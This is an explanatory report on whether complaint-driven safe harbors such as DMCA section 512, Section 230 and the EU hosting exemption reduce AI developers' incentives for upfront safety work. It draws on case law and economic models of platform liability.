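# Does notice-and-takedown liability discourage AI developers from investing in safety?

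## How complaint-driven liability works and what AI safety work it might affect

Notice-and-takedown is a liability rule under which a firm that handles other people's material avoids liability for a harmful item if it removes the item promptly after a complaint. The best-known version is in US copyright law, which has applied it since 1998 to websites that store what their users upload. Lawyers use the term "safe harbor" for this kind of protection, which is open to any firm that meets stated conditions.

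AI developers now face a version of the problem that platforms faced in the 1990s. A chatbot or image generator produces far more material than staff could read before it reaches users, and some of it will defame a person, copy a protected work or help someone commit a crime. Who should be liable for that remains unsettled. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), leaves the main questions open, including whether AI liability should depend on fault, how it should fit with advance regulation, and what safe harbors might be worth considering. The AI developer Anthropic had told the agency that holding developers solely responsible for all potential harms "could hinder progress in AI".

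A platform-style safe harbor would be one way to limit that exposure. The worry is that a firm that faces no liability until it receives a complaint may see little return on upfront prevention, meaning spending that lowers the number or severity of harms before anyone complains. Most safety work at AI developers is of this kind.

### Paying after harm and taking care before it

Ex post liability is any duty to pay that arises after harm happens, whether or not a complaint came first. An ex ante duty legally requires precautions before harm happens, and a regulator can enforce it without any victim. For example, a driver who injures a pedestrian owes compensation ex post, while a driver who breaches an ex ante duty to maintain the brakes can fail an inspection without having hit anyone.

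AI developers already have ex ante duties in some places. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes a California law, signed in September 2026, under which companies that build chatbots must evaluate the dangers their models pose to children, explain what they did to remove those dangers, and undergo an independent audit. A developer that skipped the audit would break that law even if no child came to harm.

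Notice-and-takedown operates ex post, meaning after harm occurs, but that alone doesn't make it weak on prevention. Ordinary tort liability, the civil law of compensation for injuries, also operates ex post, and it can still give a firm a strong reason to be careful because damages include harm that occurred before anyone complained. Tort law has two main standards for deciding whether a firm owes damages. Under strict liability, a firm is liable for harm it caused, however careful it was, while under negligence it is liable only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care.

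Suppose a fake intimate image sits on a website for thirty days before the woman it depicts finds it and complains, and the site deletes it on day thirty-one. Under strict liability, the site would owe her for all thirty-one days. Under negligence, it would owe her only if a reasonably careful site would have kept the image off or found it sooner. Under notice-and-takedown, it would owe her nothing, because it acted promptly once she complained. She could still sue whoever uploaded the image, if she could find them. The first thirty days matter most for the incentive question, because spending on prevention would have shortened or avoided them.

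### One complaint under section 512(c)

Most discussion of takedown rules takes as its model section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998. Subsection (c), in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, covers material that a service stores "at the direction of a user". The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes the arrangement as a "grand bargain" in which internet companies get shelter from most liability in exchange for cooperating with copyright owners.

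When a photographer finds her picture on a site where users post images, the site is protected from liability only if it had certain things in place before she complains. It must have named an agent to receive complaints and registered that agent with the Copyright Office. It must have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and it must not interfere with the standard technical tools that copyright owners use to identify their works. It also must not earn money directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

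She must send the agent a written notice with her signature and contact details. The notice must identify the photograph and give enough information for the site to find the infringing copy. She must also state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized and declare, under penalty of perjury, that she has authority to complain. If she leaves out most of this, a court will not treat the notice as evidence that the site knew of the infringement. If she includes the essentials but gets the rest wrong, the court will disregard the notice for that purpose only if the site tried to help her fix it.

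Once a valid notice arrives, the site must remove the picture or disable access to it "expeditiously". Congress set no deadline in hours. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, an official guide to the system, explains that the acceptable time depends on the type and size of the service, and that larger services generally have to act faster. The site must also promptly tell the uploader what it has done. If it does so and follows the remaining steps, it isn't liable to the uploader for a good-faith removal, even if the picture later proves lawful.

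The uploader can then send a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake and accepting the jurisdiction of a federal court. The site forwards it to the photographer. Unless she tells the site that she has filed a lawsuit, the site must restore the picture ten to fourteen business days after receiving the counter-notice. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice can owe damages to those it harms.

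If everyone follows these steps, the site pays no damages for the period when the picture was up. It pays only to run its complaint desk. The process covers only the copy the photographer reported. The Copyright Office warns complainants in its guide that material may seem to return because a different copy has appeared, and she would ordinarily send another notice for that copy. A stricter design, notice-and-staydown, would require the site to keep a reported item and copies of it from reappearing.

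The site may also ignore the notice, since responding is always voluntary, as the U.S. Copyright Office stresses. It then loses its safe harbor, but the photographer must still prove in court that the site infringed her copyright or facilitated its users' infringement. A site's incentive to comply therefore depends on how much it fears liability under ordinary copyright law.

Subsection (m) matters most for prevention. Under it, a service's protection cannot depend on whether it monitors its service or looks for infringement, apart from a narrow exception for the standard technical tools. A site that never searches for stolen photographs can have the same protection as one that searches constantly.

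Section 512 also requires a site to act, even without a formal complaint, when it has actual knowledge of infringement or red-flag knowledge, meaning awareness of facts that make infringement apparent. Courts have had to decide how much awareness counts as red-flag knowledge, and the standard they set affects whether a firm gains or loses by looking for infringement.

### Section 230 and the European hosting exemption

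A person whom a user defames on the same website has a much weaker position against the site than the photographer. Section 230 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. It contains no notice procedure or deadline. It gives services blanket immunity, meaning protection from liability even after a complaint, with exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law and certain sex-trafficking claims. Copyright complaints follow section 512 instead because of the intellectual property exception.

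The second part of Section 230, which lawyers call Good Samaritan protection, shields a service from liability for restricting, in good faith, access to material it considers objectionable. One of Congress's stated aims was to remove disincentives to develop blocking and filtering technology, so even the most generous of the platform protections was partly meant to encourage prevention. Section 230's immunity for publishing content covers only information from *another* "information content provider", and that term includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information, which is an obvious problem for a company whose model composes the text.

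European law is closer to section 512 but much broader. Article 6 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA), a 2022 regulation, exempts a hosting service from liability for illegal content its users store if it does not know of the content or removes it expeditiously after learning of it. For damages claims, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent is enough to end the exemption. The rule covers every kind of illegal content, from counterfeit goods to hate speech. Under Article 7, a service does not lose the exemption solely because it investigates its own site diligently and in good faith. Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, whereas section 512(m) only prevents monitoring from being a condition of the safe harbor.

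### What prevention means at an AI developer

A host mainly decides whether to keep or delete an item. An AI developer can intervene at many more points, several of them long before any harmful item exists. The table lists the main kinds of safety work and what a complaint about a particular output could prompt in each case.

| Measure | What the developer does | What a complaint could trigger |
|---|---|---|
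| Data filtering | Removes dangerous or unlawful material before training | Nothing in the current model; perhaps cleaner data for the next |
| Safety training | Trains the model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended | A later round of training on the reported failure |
| Red-teaming | Has testers try to provoke harmful behavior, usually before release | A new test case |
| Output classifiers | Runs separate software that checks responses and blocks harmful ones | A block on the reported output and close variants |
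| Misuse monitoring | Looks for signs of abuse across accounts | Investigation or suspension of the reported account |
| Staged release | Gives access to small groups first and widens it as evidence comes in | Withdrawal of a feature already on the market |

Complaints fit output classifiers and misuse monitoring best. Both operate while people are using the system and resemble what hosts already do. Blocking an output is similar to deleting a hosted item, and suspending an abusive account is similar to applying the repeat-infringer policy in section 512. Complaints fit data filtering worst, because by the time one arrives the developer has finished training the model and cannot remove a document from it the way a website deletes a file. A complaint also comes too late to affect the original decision to release in stages, though it might lead the developer to reverse course.

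Deleting one photograph from a website does nothing about the next one. Deleting one AI output does even less, since the same model can produce a near-copy for the next person who asks. But a developer that responds to a complaint by retraining the model or adjusting a classifier may prevent a whole class of later outputs. That fix comes too late for the person who complained but counts as upfront prevention for everyone after. How much prevention a takedown rule would lead to therefore depends heavily on whether "takedown" means removing one output or fixing the model behavior that produced it.

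A section 512 notice also assumes that the injured person has seen the item and can say where it is. That works tolerably for a fake image on a public page but poorly for a private conversation in which a chatbot helps a user plan a fraud, because only the user sees the output, and the user wanted it. The victims may not know that an AI system played a part, and NTIA observed that it can be hard to prove, or even recognize, an AI system's role in a harm. This difficulty hampers ordinary lawsuits too, but it is worse for a rule triggered only by complaints, since a firm under tort law still faces the risk that a victim will work out the system's role years later and sue.

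### Which takedown duties reach AI firms

The question is still partly hypothetical. Neither section 512, the DSA nor the newer US law on intimate images lets a developer avoid liability for whatever its model generates just by responding to complaints. As of December 2026, the takedown rules that do apply to AI firms are narrower.

In copyright, the simplest case, an AI company that stores files for its users can claim section 512(c) protection for those files on the same terms as any other host. The section covers material stored "at the direction of a user," which fits an uploaded photograph well but is a much weaker fit for an answer written by the company's own model.

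The federal Take It Down Act sets a stricter rule for intimate images. Since May 19, 2026, covered platforms have had to remove nonconsensual intimate images, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency that enforces the Act. Unlike section 512, the Act penalizes platforms that don't comply and doesn't let them opt out. It applies to some AI tools. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports warnings to a dozen services that digitally undress people in photographs and allegedly offered no way to request removal. It is less clear whether the Act covers general-purpose chatbots. According to the FTC's warning letter, covered platforms include services that mainly provide a forum for users' content and services that regularly publish, host or make available nonconsensual intimate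 images.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the DSA on August 31, 2026. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the end of November as the deadline for compliance. The extra obligations have little to do with takedown, and OpenAI could not meet them by handling complaints efficiently. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists risk assessments, mitigation measures, independent audits, data access and transparency reports, all for the chatbot's search function.

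Much of the other recent lawmaking on AI also sets rules ex ante. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve US states with laws on companion chatbots. Three of those laws were in force by September 2026, and nine take effect in 2027. Common provisions include safeguards for minors and protocols for users in crisis. New York went further in October and banned a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to a child. Levy reports that the state attorney general can enforce the ban from January 1.

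State governments are meanwhile testing ex post liability without a takedown condition. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection law, alleging harm to children and deception of adults. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued Elon Musk's company SpaceX over sexualized images from its Grok chatbot. According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), one of Oregon's claims is that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was in itself an unlawful trade practice. If a court accepts that argument, the company could be liable for the safeguards it had when it offered the product, whether or not anyone had complained.

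## The case that waiting for complaints leaves prevention unrewarded

Critics of notice-and-takedown argue that a firm pays for a safeguard while most of the benefit goes to people outside the firm, such as a woman spared a fake image of herself or a retiree spared a fraud. Ordinary liability law gives the firm a share of that benefit, because it avoids claims for the harm it prevents, but a takedown rule gives it almost none.

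### A $20 million safeguard

A hypothetical firm's product causes 100 incidents a year, each costing the victim $1 million. A safeguard costing $20 million a year would cut the number of incidents to 20, preventing $80 million of harm and leaving society $60 million better off. Victims report 30% of incidents, each report costs the firm $50,000 to handle, and prompt handling always keeps the firm inside its safe harbor.

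| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 20 |
| Harm to victims | $100 million | $20 million |
| Reports | 30 | 6 |
| Cost of handling reports | $1.5 million | $0.3 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $0 | $20 million |
| What the firm pays | $1.5 million | $20.3 million |

The safeguard would leave the firm $18.8 million worse off, so the firm doesn't buy it. The safeguard would prevent $80 million of harm but save the firm only $1.2 million on handling reports, or one and a half cents per dollar of harm prevented. The firm would still buy a measure that prevented the same harm for less than $1.2 million. A takedown rule therefore leaves firms some reason to buy cheap safeguards, and the concern is that they will forgo expensive ones.

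Low reporting makes the problem worse but doesn't cause it. If every victim complained, the firm would pay $5 million without the safeguard and $21 million with it, so it still wouldn't buy the safeguard. The bigger problem is that a report costs the firm $50,000, while the incident behind it costs the victim $1 million. If the firm instead faced strict liability and the same 30% of victims recovered their losses in full, it would pay $30 million without the safeguard and $26 million with it, leaving legal costs aside, so it would buy the safeguard.

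The safeguard would also be worth buying under the takedown rule if each report cost more than about $830,000 to handle, since it eliminates 24 reports a year. Reading an email and deleting a file costs far less. But if a takedown duty required an AI developer to fix the model behavior behind a reported output, some reports could be very expensive, and the developer would have a much stronger reason to avoid them.

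The firm might also lose customers when its product hurts people. The safeguard prevents 80 incidents, so if each one would have cost the firm more than $250,000 in lost business, the safeguard would save the firm more than it costs, even if reports cost nothing to handle and the law imposed no liability.

### When customers supply the incentive

Law and economics scholars have long disagreed about how often the threat of lost business is enough to make companies invest in safety. In a 2010 article, the legal scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that product liability adds little to the safety of widely sold goods. They reasoned that buyers pay more for safer products and avoid dangerous ones, that regulators watch the market, and that lawsuits are expensive. Amazon's lawyers have cited the article in court.

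In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) accept that this reasoning may work in mature industries with well-informed buyers. They doubt it works for online platforms, which have no strong safety regulator and whose users know little about the risks. One of their cases concerns an Ohio high school student who died in 2014 after taking caffeine powder that a friend had bought on Amazon. Reviewers had posted warnings about the powder on the site, with links to a report of an earlier death. Amazon kept selling it, and the Ohio courts held that the company wasn't liable.

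Market incentives are weakest when the victim is a bystander, unlike that student, who was using something a customer had chosen to buy. Spier and Van Loo compare the platform to a polluting factory, whose customers don't breathe the smoke and so won't pay extra to reduce it. When fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on social media, they harmed her whether or not she had an account, so she couldn't protect herself by switching to another platform.

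The platform may even profit from the harm, since scandalous material attracts viewers and therefore advertisers. In the safeguard example, the firm could then lose no business from each incident, or even gain some.

The pornography site Pornhub is their most detailed example. A production company called GirlsDoPorn lied to young women about where it would distribute videos of them, then put the videos on Pornhub, where its channel drew more than 600 million views. Many of the women asked Pornhub to remove the videos, but at first it left them up. Twenty-two women won $12.8 million from GirlsDoPorn, which had declared bankruptcy, and there may be as many as 400 victims in total.

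This is a strong case against blanket immunity but weaker evidence against notice-and-takedown. The women did complain, and a takedown rule would have given Pornhub a reason to act on their complaints. Spier and Van Loo themselves suggest making a site liable only after someone in a video has notified it, as one way to keep sites from also removing lawful pornography. Under such a rule, Pornhub would still owe the women nothing for the views before their complaints.

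There is also little research showing that the alternative, product liability, makes products safer, as Spier and Van Loo acknowledge. A well-known study of many industries by the law professor George Priest found no connection between the growth of product litigation and accident rates. Regulation and other influences on accidents may have changed at the same time, so the study doesn't show that liability has no effect. But the critics' case rests more on economic reasoning than on measured results.

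The market will probably reward AI developers much more for safety work that protects their customers than for work that protects bystanders. Subscribers will notice if a chatbot gives them bad answers, and some will cancel. They are less likely to notice or care if it helps a stranger defraud somebody else, and the person committing the fraud may be a satisfied customer.

### When the wrongdoer can't pay

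If fraudsters had to pay for all the harm they cause, fraud would stop being profitable and there would be less reason to sue the platform. But many wrongdoers are anonymous, live abroad or are judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause.

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, use a mathematical model to work out when a platform should be held liable. In the basic version, advertisers pay a platform for each contact with a user. Some advertisers are harmful, and the platform can identify them only by spending money on audits. The more it spends, the more of them it catches and blocks.

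An example with invented figures that fit the model shows how the result arises. A contact with a user is worth $10 to a safe advertiser and $12 to a harmful one. An injury costs the user $100. The harmful advertiser injures one user in five, and the safe one injures one in fifty. On average, a contact with a harmful advertiser does $20 of harm for a gain of $12, a net loss to society of $8.

If harmful advertisers had to pay for the injuries they cause, each would expect to pay $20 to gain $12, so none would join. Making the platform liable as well would achieve nothing. But if harmful advertisers have no assets to pay with, they all join. The platform charges $10 per contact, the most that safe advertisers will pay, and collects the same $10 from harmful ones. If it isn't liable, it therefore has no reason to spend anything on finding them. Hua and Spier prove that a platform without liability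 does no auditing whenever harmful advertisers' own liability is low enough.

If the platform must pay the full $100 for each injury, it loses $10 on an average contact with a harmful advertiser, because it collects $10 and expects to pay $20. It therefore starts auditing. It audits slightly too much, because it loses $10 on each of these contacts while society loses only $8. The $2 difference is the harmful advertiser's profit, which economists include in society's total but the platform ignores. Setting the platform's liability at $90 per injury would correct this. Someone who doesn't count a fraudster's profit as a benefit would set liability at the full $100.

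The case for liability weakens when users must agree to each transaction, as on a retail site. If shoppers can see how carefully the site screens its sellers and take full account of the possible harm, they will pay less on a badly screened site. The site then has enough reason to screen, and Hua and Spier find that liability is unnecessary and can reduce welfare. If shoppers can't see the screening, liability helps even when they fully understand the risks. If all the harm falls on bystanders, shoppers ignore it, and the site has as little incentive to screen as in the advertising case.

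Like the shoppers who can't see the screening, AI users can't see most red-teaming and misuse monitoring. People who misuse AI to commit fraud or make fake sexual images will often be hard to identify or unable to pay damages. Both points favor holding the developer liable.

Hua and Spier's model doesn't include complaints, however. They compare degrees of liability, including none, but don't examine a takedown rule. Their result applies to such a rule only for harm that happens before a complaint, because the rule gives the firm a reason to act afterward.

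The model also applies only when someone other than the platform is the wrongdoer. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for somebody may cause harm even if its user meant none. Spier and Van Loo exclude cases in which the platform itself causes the harm because, they say, the economic argument for liability is easy there.

### Charging for the harm nobody reports

A third group of critics does study notice-and-takedown directly. *Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms* (De Chiara, Manna and colleagues, 2024) models a site that decides how strict a copyright filter to build. A stricter filter blocks more infringing uploads, but also more lawful ones, such as parodies and quotations. The copyright owner then finds some of the infringing uploads that got through and sends notices.

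The site always complies, because processing a notice costs less than paying damages. It therefore never pays any damages, and the owner's losses don't enter its decision about the filter. What it gains from making the filter slightly stricter, before subtracting the cost of the filter itself, is

(1 − β)ηk − A[γβ + (1 − β)(1 − η)]

Here β is the share of uploads that are lawful, η is the chance that the owner finds an infringing item, k is the cost of processing a notice, and A is the advertising revenue from an item that stays online. The filter blocks lawful uploads γ times as often as infringing ones, where γ is at most one.

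The first part of the formula is what the site saves by processing fewer notices. The second is the advertising revenue it loses when the filter blocks lawful uploads and infringing ones that nobody would have reported. If notices cost nothing to process, the site has no reason to build a filter.

Filtering has a further benefit to society, (1 − β)(1 − η)H, where H is the harm from an infringing item that stays online. The site ignores this benefit because it comes from preventing harm that nobody would report. The site also ignores the loss to users and uploaders when the filter blocks something they value. Its filter is too weak if the harm is large and the owner misses most infringements, but it can be too strict if users and uploaders value the material highly enough.

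The model therefore doesn't prove that a safe harbor always produces too little prevention. Summarizing the work in *The Economics of Online Copyright*, De Chiara, Manna and colleagues describe the expected problem as too much reliance on notices and too little investment in filters. That outcome is more likely for serious harms, where H is large.

They propose lifting the safe harbor and making the site pay the state for every infringement the owner detects, even if the site removes the item at once. If we leave out the value to users and uploaders, the right charge is H(1 − η)/η.

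In the safeguard example, victims report 30% of incidents and each incident causes $1 million in harm, so the charge would be about $2.33 million per report. Thirty reports would then cost the firm $70 million, which equals the harm from the 70 unreported incidents. Including handling costs, the firm would pay $71.5 million without the safeguard and $34.3 million with it, so it would buy the safeguard.

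The formula leaves out the reported incidents on the assumption that prompt removal prevents their harm. That may be reasonable for a pirated film that the owner finds within minutes, but not for a fake intimate image that has been online for a month. If the reported incidents had also done their full damage, the charge would have to rise to about $3.33 million.

Spier and Van Loo reach a similar conclusion about lawsuits. They favor damages above the victim's own loss when many other victims never sue.

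### What the charge assumes about mistakes

In the basic version of the model, the filter makes mistakes but the copyright owner never does. This matters because the state would use notices to judge how good the filter is. Real copyright owners often search with software that also flags lawful material, so if sites had to pay for every notice, they would sometimes be paying for the copyright owners' errors.

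De Chiara and colleagues therefore add a version in which owners can make mistakes and sites can contest notices in court. A site that fears heavy damages if it loses will remove whatever the owner reports, and an owner who knows this has no reason to check notices before sending them. This leads to over-removal, where sites block or delete lawful material to avoid liability. To prevent it, the researchers would also penalize owners who lose in court.

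A larger penalty for sites that lose in court requires a larger penalty for owners who lose. In one worked case, an infringement causes 1,000 units of harm. If an owner who loses pays nothing, a site that loses should pay only about 12 units. For the owner to recover the full 1,000 from a site that loses, an owner who loses would have to pay about 670. The model therefore doesn't support lifting the safe harbor without also penalizing careless complaints.

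The proposal would also leave some parties worse off. In one simulation without mistaken notices, total welfare was 38% higher than under the current rule, but the copyright owner gained while the site, its users and its uploaders all lost. The 38% depends on the figures the researchers chose, so it is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be in practice.

De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge that a government would need a lot of information to set the charge. For AI, the hardest number to find would be the share of harmful incidents that anyone detects. If that share were 50%, the charge for a $1 million harm would be $1 million per report. At 10%, it would be $9 million. Copyright owners can at least search a public site and estimate what they have missed, but nobody has a comparable way to count frauds planned in private chatbot conversations.

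### When complaints become expensive

Defenders of takedown rules can accept most of this and still reply that complaints are expensive to handle in large numbers. The same formula supports them, because in the model a site builds a stricter filter when notices cost more to process and when owners get better at finding infringements. A firm that receives enough complaints may decide that prevention is cheaper than handling them.

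Notice-and-takedown is most likely to encourage prevention in copyright. Online services receive more than a million infringement notices a day, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 Study*. Even if each notice cost only a dollar to handle, a million a day would cost the industry $365 million a year. Spier and Van Loo credit the DMCA with pushing platforms to crack down on infringement, and note that YouTube took more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022. More than 99% of these were automated, mostly through systems such as its matching tool, Content ID. Spier and Van Loo also accept a notice requirement where it would be especially hard for a platform to detect the harm itself.

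A government could strengthen this effect by making complaints more expensive to handle. De Chiara and colleagues consider requiring sites to give more information about each decision, much as the DSA does for content moderation. They prefer a charge because it only moves money from the site to the state, while extra paperwork takes staff time that could go to something useful.

Despite the volume of notices, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded in a 2020 report that the safe-harbor system had become "unbalanced". Among other things, it thought practice had drifted from Congress's intent on repeat infringers and on how much a service must know before it loses protection. This was the first government study of how well notice-and-takedown works, and its first round drew more than 92,000 written submissions.

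But it recommended adjustments, not wholesale change. Its finding also concerns the balance between copyright owners and online services, not whether the rule gives services enough reason to invest in prevention. A service could prevent much infringement and still leave owners with an unfair share of the work.

The counterargument that a large volume of complaints can make prevention worthwhile is strongest when victims are organized, know what to look for and can search for it cheaply. Film studios and record labels meet all three conditions. They could plausibly send an AI company thousands of complaints about copied characters or songs, at least where the outputs appear in public, and the company might find it cheaper to block those outputs in advance. The counterargument is weakest for harm that begins in private chatbot conversations, which only the developer can search.

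## The case that protection from liability makes prevention possible

Defenders of immunity reply that a firm will search its own service only if searching doesn't make it liable for whatever it misses. Their argument grew out of two defamation cases from the 1990s, in which an online service that screened its users' messages was in a worse legal position than one that didn't.

### CompuServe and Prodigy

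Under traditional US defamation law, a publisher such as a newspaper is liable for a defamatory statement it prints, even if someone else wrote it. A distributor such as a bookstore or library is liable only if it knew of the statement or had reason to know of it. Neither category clearly fit a company that let strangers post messages to each other.

CompuServe sold access to an electronic library with more than 150 forums. One forum carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism that an outside company wrote and uploaded without CompuServe seeing it first. The makers of a competing product sued over several remarks, including one that called their business a "new start-up scam". In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), excerpted in the law-course readings *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?*, a federal court in New York ruled for CompuServe. The court considered CompuServe no different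 from a library or newsstand, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that it knew or should have known what was in the newsletter.

Prodigy marketed itself as a service for families. Its two million subscribers posted about 60,000 messages a day, and Prodigy used software to screen them for offensive language. It also contracted with "Board Leaders", who enforced its guidelines and could delete messages. In October 1994, an anonymous user of its Money Talk board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud, and the brokerage sued.

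In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Ain held that Prodigy was a publisher. He agreed that online boards should generally count as distributors, but thought Prodigy had made a "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" and had to accept the liability that went with it. He ruled only on Prodigy's status, not on whether it owed damages. Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit after Prodigy apologized, according to a headline in the Digital Media Law Project's record of the case.

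The legal scholar Eric Goldman uses the term "moderator's dilemma" for the choice a firm faces when reviewing content exposes it to more liability than ignoring it. Ain anticipated the objection that services would stop moderating, and answered that customers who wanted a family-friendly service would pay enough to make up for the extra liability.

Some invented figures show when that would be true. Suppose users post 1,000 messages. Of these, 950 are ordinary and earn the service $1 each, while the other 50 are so unpleasant that each costs it $5 in lost customers. Each ordinary message has a 0.5% chance of doing somebody $100 of harm, an average of 50 cents per message. If the service removes nothing, it has no liability and makes $700. If it removes the unpleasant messages, it becomes liable for the ordinary ones and makes $475, so it does better by leaving everything up. Ain's answer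 would work if each unpleasant message cost the service more than $9.50, because it would then make more by moderating, even with the liability.

### Section 230 and the man who kept complaining

Congress removed the dilemma in 1996 with section 230, which protects a service whether it moderates or not. The service in the example could therefore delete the 50 unpleasant messages and make $950. Good Samaritan protection covers the removal even of constitutionally protected material, and the law gives similar protection to companies that supply others with blocking tools. When Congress exposed services to certain sex-trafficking claims in 2018, it kept the protection for good-faith removals.

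Courts have read Section 230 to protect an online service even after someone complains to it about a post. The leading case began on April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, when an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The ad told buyers to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the shirts. Zeran called AOL that day, and an employee promised to remove the post, but more appeared over the next four days. By April 30, he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes, and he couldn't change his number because he ran his business from it.

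Zeran sued AOL for removing the posts too slowly, refusing to publish a retraction and failing to screen for similar posts. He argued that section 230 protected AOL only as a publisher, and that AOL was still liable as a distributor once he reported the posts. Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997), writing for a federal appeals court in *Zeran v. America Online*, rejected this argument. He reasoned that defamation law treats a distributor as one kind of publisher, and that liability on notice would defeat Congress's purpose in passing section 230.

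A service would be liable for leaving a message up but not for taking it down, so it would have "a natural incentive simply to remove messages upon notification", whether or not they were defamatory. Anyone who disliked a message could create that incentive for free by notifying the service. Wilkinson also thought that services would stop screening messages, because screening would alert them to more questionable ones and so give plaintiffs a stronger basis for suing.

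If the court was right about screening, a takedown rule could lead to less prevention than blanket immunity. But the court was predicting how services would behave, and it decided the case on the pleadings, before either side had gathered evidence about that. Immunity can also leave a victim without a remedy. Zeran had complained repeatedly about an obvious hoax, and AOL owed him nothing. The law professor Sylvain, in *AOL v. Zeran*, calls the ruling a "cyberlibertarian hack" that has run its course.

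Section 230 has become less valuable to the services it protects. In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a service can't immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses to apply the immunity. Masnick and Beadon explain in *Section 230* that the judges treated the law as a defense against liability, not as a right to avoid being sued. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026), writing for the digital rights group EFF, argues that services will now have to fight long lawsuits they would eventually win, and will take down more speech to avoid them. These legal costs are a poor incentive for safety if careful firms have to pay them as well as careless ones.

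### A model of keeping, deleting and checking

In *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (2023), the law professor Grimmelmann and the economist Zhang express these arguments mathematically. They place each item users post at a position x on a line from best to worst. Hosting an item earns the platform revenue p(x) and gives society a benefit s(x). With probability λ(x), the item is harmful and a victim suffers a loss of h. The platform knows this probability but not which items are harmful.

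As x rises, the platform's revenue p(x) and the social benefit s(x) fall, while the probability of harm rises. Grimmelmann and Zhang assume that s(x) is always greater than p(x), because a platform never captures the whole value of a post. They also assume that the harm h is greater than s(x), so society is better off without any item that is definitely harmful.

On average, hosting an item is worth s(x) − λ(x)h to society. A platform acting in society's interest would therefore host items up to the point where

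s(x) = λ(x)h

and remove everything worse. A platform with blanket immunity doesn't pay for the harm, so it hosts everything that makes money and stops where p(x) = 0. Under strict liability, it pays for all the harm and makes p(x) − λ(x)h on each item, so it stops where

p(x) = λ(x)h.

The expected harm, λ(x)h, rises along the line and meets the lower curve, p(x), before it meets s(x). Between those two points, p(x) < λ(x)h < s(x), so hosting an item benefits society on balance but loses the platform money. The platform removes these items, so strict liability always causes over-removal when p is below s. If p and s were equal, the two points would be the same and strict liability would be efficient.

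Suppose every post is worth $10 to society and $1 to the platform, and a harmful post does $100 of damage. Hosting a post then benefits society on average if its chance of being harmful is below 10%. A strictly liable platform would remove any post with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. An immune platform would host even a post with a 90% chance, at an average net loss to society of $80. An immune platform may also remove posts that are valuable to other people if those posts lose it money.

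The platform has another option, which is to pay a cost c to find out for certain whether an item is harmful. If it then removes the item only when it is harmful, the check is worth (1 − λ)s − c to society. That is better than leaving the item up, and better than removing it unread, when

c/(h − s) < λ < 1 − c/s.

A strictly liable platform makes the same calculation with p in place of s. The table gives the results for the same posts if a check costs 50 cents. It also includes results for a negligence rule, which in this model means the platform is liable only for items riskier than a threshold that a court or regulator sets.

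| | Leaves up unread | Checks | Deletes unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | Risk below 0.6% | 0.6% to 95% | Above 95% |
| Strict liability | Risk below 0.5% | 0.5% to 50% | Above 50% |
| Negligence, with the best threshold | Risk below 0.6% | 0.6% to 50% | Above 50% |
| Blanket immunity | Every post that makes money | Nothing | Only posts that lose money |

Suppose a post has a 60% chance of being harmful and a check costs 50 cents. The check has a 40% chance of saving a harmless post worth $10 to society, so society would gain $3.50 on average. The post is worth only $1 to the platform, which would spend 50 cents for an expected gain of 40 cents, so it deletes the post unread. If a check cost $2, a strictly liable platform would never check anything and would delete every post with a risk of harm above 1%. Liability would prevent harm in that case, but crudely, because the platform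 would delete harmless posts along with harmful ones.

A negligence rule stops the platform from checking posts that aren't worth checking, but the platform still deletes too many posts without reading them. The regulator would also need to know the benefits, harms, probabilities and checking costs to set the threshold for liability correctly. If the threshold is too low, the rule works like strict liability, and if it is too high, the rule works like immunity.

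### When the platform knows, and when somebody complains

Grimmelmann and Zhang call liability a strict improvement over immunity when a platform already knows that a particular item is harmful, provided that courts require actual knowledge and don't accept a high probability of harm as a substitute. The cost of investigating that item, c, is then zero, so liability leads the platform to remove something society wants removed and gives it no reason to delete anything else.

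This result takes the platform's knowledge as given, whereas Wilkinson worried about how the platform gets it. A platform that is liable only for what it knows can keep the $1 from a risky post by not checking. If it spends 50 cents on a check, it may have to give up the $1 as well. The rule is therefore good at getting known harms removed but gives the platform no reason to look for others.

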